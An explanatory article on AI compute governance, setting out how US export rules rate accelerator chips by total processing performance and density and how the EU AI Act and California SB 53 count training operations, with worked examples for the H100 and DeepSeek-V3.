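# Chip performance thresholds for export and training-compute thresholds for AI models

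## What the two kinds of threshold measure

Chip performance thresholds and training-compute thresholds are numerical limits that governments use to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Chip thresholds apply to hardware. The United States rates advanced chips by their speed, and a company needs the government's permission to sell a chip above the limit to China or certain other countries. Training-compute thresholds apply to AI models, the programs that run on this hardware. The European Union (EU) measures the arithmetic used to train a model, and a developer whose model exceeds the limit must test it for dangers and is accountable to a regulator.

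Writers on AI policy call both numbers compute thresholds, which invites confusion. The chip threshold is based on how fast a chip can do arithmetic, and the training threshold on the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, so you can't work out one from the other.

### Operations, rates and totals

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI programs mostly work with floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. Only the slash reliably distinguishes speed from amount, because *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOPS for the speed, while many engineers use FLOPs for the amount.

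Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A week has 604,800 seconds. An A100 running at full speed all week would therefore perform

312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Ten A100s would perform 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in the same week, and a single A100 would perform as many in ten weeks. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to an International AI Safety Report estimate cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Performing that many operations in a week would take more than half a million A100s at full speed. The true number would be higher, because no real chip keeps up full speed for a week.

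A limit on chip speed doesn't cap total computation, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them or running them for longer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks US officials may have had this in mind when they tightened the chip limits in October 2023, because a Chinese company could still train a large model on chips under the limit if it bought enough of them. A limit on total computation closes this gap, but it doesn't identify which machine did the work or where.

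### Inside an accelerator

An AI chip, or accelerator, specialises in multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), because that is most of what an AI model does. *How to Think About TPUs*, from the Google DeepMind online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes Google's accelerator, the TPU, as little more than a matrix-multiplying core attached to a stack of fast memory. The core contains the arithmetic units, and the operations per second on a chip's data sheet measure their speed.

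Those units can only work on numbers that have reached them from memory. A model's numbers are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips packaged beside the processor, and must be moved from there to the core. The H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. That is roughly 300 operations for every byte moved. A job that needs fewer operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic units idle while they wait for memory.

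Whether a job clears that bar depends largely on how many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the chip processes at once. At 16 bits, each of the model's stored numbers takes up two bytes, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it for each token. A batch of B tokens therefore involves 2B operations for every two bytes fetched, or B operations per byte, so an H100 needs a batch of around 300 tokens to stay busy. Training easily supplies that many. A chip writing an answer for a single user produces one token at a time and has to fetch the stored numbers again for each, so it uses roughly 1/300 of its arithmetic capacity. Operators recover much of the loss by serving many users together.

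Two chips with similar arithmetic speeds can therefore perform quite differently in practice. Google's TPU v6e has 92% of the H100's arithmetic speed but less than half its memory bandwidth. The textbook *How to Scale Your Model* warns in its introduction that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily deliver only a tenth of that if memory limits it.

Large models do not fit on one chip, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well. When two chips share a matrix multiplication, each works out part of the answer and sends it to the other. Adding chips shortens the arithmetic but increases the time spent communicating. In the textbook's example, the link carries 45 billion bytes per second in each direction, about an eighteenth of the rate at which the chip can read its own memory. The side of the matrices that the chips divide between them must be more than 8,755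 numbers long before arithmetic, rather than the link, limits the speed.

The first US chip controls, in October 2022, included link speed in the test. Nvidia then designed the A800 for China by cutting the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, as Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. A year later the regulators dropped the link-speed criterion because they had concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI development, would also leave memory and links out of the main trigger, because these measures are complicated and vary between systems, while a count of operations gives a clear line. That is a fair point about drafting rules, but a line based on operations alone treats an H100 and a TPU v6e as nearly equal.

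A chip's arithmetic speed depends on the bit length, the number of bits that represent each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip processes them faster. Google's TPU v5e performs 197 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 394 trillion on 8-bit ones. Switching a job from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the bytes to move but leaves the number of operations unchanged. The US export rating accounts for bit length by weighting speed by it. Training totals are generally not weighted this way, and Heim and Koessler count all types of operation alike.

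Data sheet figures can also be misleading. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice the figure above, marked "with sparsity". The chip reaches that speed only when the matrices have zeros in a particular pattern, which lets it skip half the work. The US export rating uses the ordinary "dense" figure, which is for matrices without such a pattern.

### Training, inference and copying

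A model consists largely of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, a developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data, and the training program adjusts the weights in steps to improve the model's output. In inference, someone runs the finished model to get an answer, a picture or a piece of code. One training run takes vastly more arithmetic than one answer, but a popular model gives many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already used most of the world's AI computing. The same accelerators can run both training and inference.

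Once a model is trained, its weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training a leading model. A chip, by contrast, can do only so much work per second, and while one customer uses that capacity, nobody else can. Whoever holds the chip can also shut others out, if necessary by disconnecting the power. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so a government has only a small number of places to watch.

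Sastry and colleagues conclude from this that rules on how people use AI models are necessary but come too late to be enough on their own. A regulator cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The remaining options are to regulate the hardware before training starts, as export controls do, and to regulate the developer while it alone has the model, as training-compute rules do.

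### Export controls and licences

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular shipment or set of shipments. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses AI chip exports and writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. About 95% of products need no licence, according to a US government guide for exporters, *US Export Licenses Navigating Issues and Resources*, but exporters are responsible for finding out whether their products need one.

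Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for (BIS, 2020). The exporter looks the item up in a control list, where advanced AI chips have the entry 3A090, and then checks the destination and the buyer. CSET applied the October 2023 rules to some example sales of the H100. In its analysis, BIS would probably refuse a licence for a sale to China. In Saudi Arabia, BIS would probably approve a sale to a subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud but refuse one to a subsidiary of China's Alibaba. A sale to a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company, would get a case-by-case review, in which officials weigh the application without leaning either way at the start. Under a presumption of denial, officials start out expecting to refuse and need a strong reason to approve.

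The chip is the same in all these cases. The performance threshold determines only whether the country and buyer are considered, and considering them serves the policy's purpose, which is to keep a capability from particular states. In 2023 BIS wrote mainly about chips that could train leading models with military uses. Its newest statement of aims, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers "training or running" advanced models and lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. (The document calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order now requires.) The Congressional Research Service adds a commercial and strategic aim, keeping the United States ahead in chips and AI.

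When a chip is exported, nobody can be sure whether it will train a weapons model, recommend videos or go unused, and the buyer's plans may change later, so BIS regulates what the chip could do. Under the rule of November 2026, an exporter also needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement can also arise after the sale if the data centre takes on such customers later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The new test otherwise depends on who the customer is and how much computing they get, and BIS still does not consider how many operations went into any model.

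Export law can in principle cover models too, since it applies to software and technology as well as goods. In January 2025 BIS issued a control on the weights of some advanced models. BIS never enforced the control, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

### Training-compute rules

The EU's AI Act is the main working example of a training-compute threshold. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable and so may pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer may argue that its model is less capable or less dangerous than the law presumes. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model (including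 by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

An American or Chinese company that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a French one, and releasing the weights for free does not remove them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

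Training compute serves as a proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. It also rises with the cost of training, so most small developers fall below the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capabilities are already an imperfect guide to risk, and that training compute is a less direct one. Both works recommend that regulators use compute to decide which models to examine, then settle the safety measures on better evidence. The EU also has a way to catch models the threshold misses, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

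Mistakes therefore have different consequences under the two systems. The developer of a harmless model above the training threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and can contest the label. A harmless sale above the chip threshold may not happen. If a chip below the threshold turns out to be very good at AI work, the government can change the rule for future shipments, but buyers keep the chips already delivered.

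| | Export control on a chip | Training-compute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Object measured | A chip | The training of a model |
| Unit | Operations per second, weighted by bit length; for some chips also how densely that speed is packed | Total operations (FLOP) |
| Time of measurement | Before shipment | Before or during training, as soon as the developer knows the model will pass the line |
| Who reports | The exporter, who classifies the chip and applies to BIS | The developer, who notifies the regulator |
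| Consequence of crossing the line | The exporter needs a licence for certain countries, buyers and uses, and BIS may refuse it | The developer must test the model, manage its risks, report incidents and secure it, unless it persuades the regulator otherwise |

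## Rating a chip for export control

To classify a chip under entry 3A090 of the US control list, an exporter calculates its total processing performance (TPP), which measures its speed, and its performance density, which measures that speed relative to the chip's area. The exporter also checks whether the maker designed or markets the chip for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) introduced this method in October 2023, a year after its first version failed. The thresholds were still the same in January 2025, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule lists no change to them.

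### Total processing performance

The calculation starts from a step called a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C). Multiplying matrices consists almost entirely of this step. TPP is the number of such steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, weighted by the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (trillions) × bit length.

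The 2 reflects a convention of data sheets, which count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Anyone starting from a data sheet can therefore skip it and multiply the listed trillions of operations per second by the bit length. With the H100's dense 16-bit figure of 989.5 trillion,

TPP = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied, or of the longer one if they differ. A chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps the running total in 32 bits counts as a 16-bit chip. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter calculates TPP for each and takes the highest. The results are often the same. For example, Google's TPU v5e is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is 3,152 at both lengths. If the chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

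Weighting by bit length also keeps the rating from rising just because a maker switches to shorter numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia arrived at a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024 for its GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of accelerator it makes). The company compared 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an old chip with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, with sparsity, on a new one. Halving the second figure to remove the sparsity and multiplying each figure by its bit length reduces the gain to a little over a hundredfold.

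All of these speeds are theoretical maximums. BIS uses the highest figure that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, whatever the chip achieves in use. Nvidia's figures assume a "boost" clock speed that, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. A measured rating would be closer to the chip's real speed, but it would vary with the test program and how well someone had tuned it, while the brochure figure is the same for every exporter.

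The October 2022 rule multiplied bit length by trillions of operations per second without defining an operation, and commenters complained that the industry had no agreed definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and wrote the multiply-accumulate formula with its technical advisory committee. The limit stayed at 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

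### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and an accelerator may contain one or several. The H100 has one logic die, which measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is

15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4.

Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area. These transistors have a part that stands up from the surface of the silicon, and chipmakers typically use them in manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres or below. CSET reports that a Commerce Department official clarified at a November 2023 briefing that the whole logic die counts, including its caches (small stores of data built into the die), but separate memory stacks packaged beside it don't.

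The choice of area matters because a larger area lowers the density. If memory stacks counted, a maker could lower a chip's density by adding memory, which would also make the chip better at AI work. If older planar dies counted, a maker could lower it by adding a large piece of cheap silicon. Under the actual definition, a maker can still lower the density by adding modern silicon, but that is expensive to produce.

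### Data centres and the two categories

The last question separates accelerators from chips for products such as gaming computers. According to CSET, officials and lawyers check whether the chip has features that only a data centre would need, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and how the company describes it in press releases and data sheets. A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres falls outside 3A090 unless its TPP is at least 4,800.

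With these answers the exporter can read off the category. The rule's two paragraphs overlap slightly, and the table below removes the overlap.

| TPP | Performance density | Entry | Data-centre chip | Other chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a | Licence | Advance notice |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | Licence | Not controlled |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b | Advance notice | Not controlled |
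| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b | Advance notice | Not controlled |
| Anything else | | None | Not controlled | Not controlled |

"Advance notice" refers to a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which the 2023 rule created for weaker data-centre chips and powerful consumer ones. For a sale to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, the exporter had to notify BIS and wait 25 days while officials considered the risk and decided whether to allow the sale. Sales to military users didn't qualify. Exporters didn't need to give notice for sales to the other countries covered by the chip controls.

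The H100, a data-centre chip, has more than three times the TPP threshold for 3A090.a, so it is covered whatever its density. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer gaming chip, is closer to the threshold. It performs about 330.3 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285. It therefore also falls under 3A090.a, but it qualifies for the exception. In CSET's reading of the 2023 rule, an exporter had to notify BIS before sending an RTX 4090 to China but could send one without a licence to a Vietnam-based subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu.

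Cutting the RTX 4090's speed by a little over 9% would bring its rating below 4,800. Because it is a gaming chip, 3A090 would then not apply to it, whatever its density. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D.

### Why density replaced link speed

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it met two conditions: a rating of at least 4,800, and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in total. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both. Its rating (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carried exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

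A chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, so lowering either number was enough to exempt it. Nvidia could have exempted the A100 by reducing its arithmetic speed by 4%, but the H100 would have had to lose about 70%. Nvidia instead slowed the links on both and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. These were basically the same chips as the originals, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, although Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter more for scientific simulation than for AI. The H800 kept a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

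Slower links hamper training, but engineers can reduce the delay by reorganising the work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s for its models and divided the work among them differently to make up for the reduced bandwidth. That news came after BIS had tightened the rule, and it supports the agency's judgement that the H800 was nearly as useful for training as the chip it replaced.

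In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed (transfer-rate) condition from 3A090. In the document making this change, BIS tells a commenter that it is keeping the condition, but the adopted text of 3A090 does not include it. A link-speed test remains in 3A991, a much broader entry that controls far weaker chips for anti-terrorism reasons.

Without the link-speed condition, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, but a buyer could still have used a larger number of smaller chips. CSET thinks officials wanted to prevent this by lowering the limit to 1,600. On its own, that would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government didn't want to control. The rule excluded the gaming chips by applying the lower limit only to data-centre chips, and it excluded the older data-centre chips by also requiring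 a minimum density. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000, which is above the lower limit. But its die measures 815 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.5, below the 3.2 at which a chip with that TPP is controlled. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that none of the pre-2019 data-centre GPUs they checked comes under either version of the rule.

The figure of 5.92 makes sense if a small chip is treated as a slice of a large one. A die with a density of 5.92 and a TPP of 4,800 would measure about 811 square millimetres, almost the same as the H100's die and near the largest size that manufacturers can produce. If it were cut into three equal dies, each would have a TPP of 1,600 and an area of about 270 square millimetres. Their density would still be 5.92, so each would need a licence, just as the large die would. BIS said the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining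 smaller chips to match the power of a restricted one.

The density test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Below that, 3A090 doesn't cover a chip, however dense it is. Ten chips rated at 1,590 have a slightly higher combined TPP than an H100, and the rule doesn't prevent a buyer from purchasing them, although they would cost more to connect and would lose more time to communication.

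A maker can also get under the thresholds by disabling part of a large die, which lowers the TPP but not the area, so the density falls too. A die the size of the H100's with its TPP cut to just under 2,400 has a density of about 2.95, below the control threshold of 3.2. A large chip cut to a TPP of 2,300 can therefore go to China freely, while a small modern chip with the same TPP needs a licence, or at least advance notice. Nvidia designed the H20 to use this gap in the rules.

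Performance density was meant to pick out chips that use silicon efficiently, which is one reason to treat a large chip with disabled arithmetic units differently from a smaller chip with the same performance. But the maker can leave the large chip's memory and links to other chips intact, and the rating doesn't include either.

### Several chips on one board

CSET explains that a maker can't avoid the controls by splitting a powerful device into separate parts on one circuit board, because export law defines an integrated circuit broadly enough to include several packaged chips bonded to the same board. The exporter must therefore calculate TPP and performance density for the whole board. Suppose a company puts two data-centre dies on a board, each with a TPP of 900 and an area of 150 square millimetres. Neither die would be controlled alone, but together they have a TPP of 1,800 and a density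 of 6, which puts the board in 3A090.a. The 2022 rule treated boards the same way.

A related entry, 4A090, covers computers and components that contain a chip at or above the 3A090.a limits. One commenter objected that a single chip shouldn't make a civilian product require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed because an exporter could otherwise avoid the control by installing the chip in a computer first.

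The entry for computers doesn't add up the performance of chips on different boards. Eight boards that are each below the thresholds remain below them when installed in one server. US export law has an older measure for whole computers, called adjusted peak performance, which combines the speeds of a machine's processors. It belongs to a separate entry, and BIS told commenters that it applies to different goods. BIS began to total TPP across a data centre only with its November 2026 rule on remote access.

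### Ordinary processors cross the line

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor at the center of most computers. In a typical AI server, one CPU coordinates four or more accelerators. BIS probably did not mean to control CPUs under 3A090. The examples in that entry include graphics processors, tensor processors and several other types but not CPUs, whereas the examples in the anti-terrorism entry do include CPUs. But the thresholds apply to any chip with a digital processor, and CPUs have become faster at AI work.

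In a later review of more than 900 products, CSET found that three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors appeared to qualify for the advance-notice exception. CPUs can reach the thresholds because designers now build matrix-multiplying units into them, partly to avoid the delay of moving data between a CPU and an accelerator, which is a nuisance when a user is waiting for a chatbot's answer. Some cloud companies have also turned to CPUs because accelerators were scarce.

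A CPU's rating is harder to work out because makers seldom publish how many AI operations their CPUs perform per second. CSET multiplied the operations that each core (one of the CPU's independent processing units) can perform per clock cycle by the number of cores and the number of cycles per second. BIS hasn't settled whether to use the base clock speed or the higher boost speed, and the choice can determine whether a CPU is controlled. For example, a hypothetical CPU with 60 cores, each capable of 2,000 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimetres of modern logic silicon performs 360 trillion operations per second at a boost speed of 3 billion cycles per second. Its TPP is 2,880 and its density 1.92, so it falls under 3A090.b. At a base speed of 2 billion cycles per second, its TPP is 1,920 and its density 1.28, so it is not controlled.

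CSET doesn't recommend outright that BIS exempt CPUs or keep them under control. An exemption would give China more processors for running AI models and free some of its scarce accelerators for training new models. But Intel earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2023, and Chinese customers who fear losing access to American processors may switch to domestic ones sooner. CSET also expects American makers to respond to the control by disabling the matrix units in versions for China. If they do, the control will keep the AI functions out of China, and most of the trade in CPUs will continue.

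### Checking a rating at the factory

An exporter selling an H100 can look up its speed, but a foundry, which makes chips designed by other companies, often has to rely on what the customer says about a chip's speed. This is a weak point in the controls because Chinese designers who cannot buy an advanced chip may try to have one made abroad.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it is difficult to judge a chip's performance from its design file, and some contracts forbid the foundry to analyse the file. Performance can also change after the silicon leaves the foundry. Another company may raise the TPP above a threshold by packaging several dies together. Makers also routinely disable parts of a die to remove defects or create a cheaper product, which can lower the TPP because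 the finished chip's export rating counts only the parts that still work. Nvidia's full H100 design, for example, has 18,432 general-purpose arithmetic cores, but the products on sale use 16,896 or 14,592.

In 2023 BIS told foundries to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could reach the thresholds, and that a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have it built into a more powerful product elsewhere. The guidance was also of little use for CPUs, since few have high-bandwidth memory.

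The 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a and are for data centres. A foundry can rebut the presumption only in the ways the rule allows, such as by showing that BIS has approved the designer. TPP remains the legal test, but at the factory BIS now relies heavily on simpler checks that the foundry and the packaging company can make themselves, chiefly of the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule left some designers fewer ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

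### Fixed thresholds and faster chips

The thresholds don't rise as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that some specifications grew much faster than others across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025.

| Specification | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (dense) | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed (dense) | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit speed | 2.05 to 3.79 years |
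| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 years |
| Release price | about 5 years |
| Power consumption | about 15 years |

At the 16-bit rate, a line of chips that starts at a TPP of 1,600 reaches 4,800 in about two and a quarter years. Gaming chips and CPUs may improve at a different pace, but if they improve at all, fixed thresholds will cover more of them. BIS anticipated this and exempted non-data-centre chips below 4,800 so that the new, lower thresholds would not gradually cover them. The RTX 4090 had already passed 4,800 when the exemption took effect.

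For countries under the controls, the same growth widens the gap between the fastest chip on the market and the fastest one they can buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated this gap by comparing TPPs, with Nvidia's B300 as the fastest chip. Under the 2022 rule the gap would have been 3.54-fold, because the H800 would still have been available. Under the thresholds in force in 2025 it was 23.6-fold, with the H20 as the best chip for sale. When the US government agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers buy the H200, the potential gap returned to 3.54-fold, because the H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H800. The gap was smaller per dollar, with the B300 offering 5.16 times the TPP of the H20 and 2.57 times that of the H200.

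These figures describe Nvidia's catalogue, so a country's actual disadvantage may be larger or smaller. The calculation assumes that the controls work and that nobody outside their reach sells comparable chips, but the study describes the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese AI chip. China's difficulty was supply, since Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was about 5% of Nvidia's, according to an estimate the study cites. Neither a comparison of single chips nor a chip's export rating measures how many chips a country can produce or a buyer has.

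### What the rating leaves out

TPP and performance density don't account for memory bandwidth, and the growth rates suggest that this omission matters more every year. If those rates held for a decade, arithmetic speed would rise nearly 130-fold and memory bandwidth about eightfold. Memory would then limit more jobs, and TPP would be a poor predictor of how fast a chip finishes them. Under 3A090.c, BIS controls separately sold high-bandwidth memory stacks that carry more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. Memory already packaged with a processor is exempt from that paragraph. The processor's rating then determines whether the product needs a licence, so a chip with modest arithmetic speed can have very fast memory without being controlled.

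Since 2023, the speed of a chip's links hasn't counted towards its rating either. A high-bandwidth socket can help show that the maker designed the chip for data centres, but it doesn't raise the chip's TPP.

A chip's rating doesn't depend on how many chips are in an order or what the buyer plans to do with them. Whether it counts as a data-centre chip depends on how the maker designed or advertised it. If a company buys Nvidia gaming chips rated below 4,800 and installs them in a data centre, they remain outside 3A090. Other export rules on end users and end uses may still apply to the sale.

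## Counting the operations in a training run

A chip's export rating comes from its maker's published specifications, but a developer has to estimate the operations in a training run, either from the model and its data or from the chips and how long they ran. DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, is a good test case because DeepSeek published the figures for both methods.

### Counting from the model

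Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In training, the program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. That takes about four more operations per parameter: two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate the adjustment. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to several small, unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ operations, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

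DeepSeek-V3 needs one adjustment. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so

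6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Putting in all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but it is offered only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of that peak they actually achieved). DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months, or 2.664 million chip-hours. The H800 does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, so at full speed the chips would have performed

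2,664,000 × 3,600 s × 989.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To match the count from the model, they must have averaged 3.3 ÷ 9.5, or about 35%, of their peak.

DeepSeek's engineers reported higher utilisation in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They put it at 38.9% or 43.7%, depending on how they count attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes arithmetic beyond the six operations per parameter. Some engineers count comparisons between all tokens, including the half that compares tokens with later ones, which a program can skip. Only the 43.7% figure includes that half.

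Zhao and colleagues calculate about 250 billion operations per token, leaving out the skippable half of attention, while the formula gives 222 billion. At 250 billion per token, 14.8 trillion tokens take 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips would have performed the same number at 38.9% of their peak, so the two methods agree when both include attention.

| Way of counting V3's pre-training | Operations |
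|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 250 billion operations per token × tokens | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours at 38.9% utilisation | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours at 40% | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours at 43.7% | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours at 50%, the Commission's assumption in its own examples | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |

V3 is below the threshold on every count, but the spread would matter for a model closer to it. The Commission lets developers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations for a run that actually passed 10²⁵.

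The simple formula also becomes less accurate as texts get longer. The figure of 250 billion is for sequences of 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek later extended V3 to 128,000 tokens, and at that length attention would add roughly 900 billion operations per token, about four times the formula's estimate. DeepSeek used only 119,000 chip-hours for the extension, so the error is small for V3, but it could be large for a developer that trains mostly on long documents or long chains of reasoning.

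An estimate based on chip performance can be wrong if it uses the peak speed for the wrong bit length. DeepSeek did part of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but its engineers measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak. Someone who combined 40% utilisation with the 8-bit peak would get 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, double the correct count. The Commission wants every operation counted equally, whatever its precision, so moving a given training run to shorter numbers leaves its count unchanged. If the developer uses the extra speed for more training, the count rises, even though it has bought no more chips and the chips' export rating is the same.

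### Which operations the law counts

Pre-training, the long first stage on a huge body of text, accounts for nearly all of V3's chip-hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 to train the model on longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which taught it to follow instructions and reason better, but together these added less than 5%. Other developers may use far more chip-hours in the later stages, so it matters whether the law includes those stages.

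The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this to mean that developers should generally count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission treats the developer's work on a model after the main training run as part of the same model, even if the model is already on sale. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

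California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the copy in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). It includes integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer couldn't avoid the count by training with whole numbers. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations.

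| Computing | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Attempts the model makes during reinforcement learning (rollouts) | Not listed, but the general rule covers them | Not listed, but probably part of reinforcement learning |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Counts | Not mentioned |
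| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses | Counts | Counts if the developer modifies an existing model |
| Training a larger model whose output teaches this one | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model to score answers | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Excluded | Not mentioned |
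| Testing the model | Excluded | Not mentioned |

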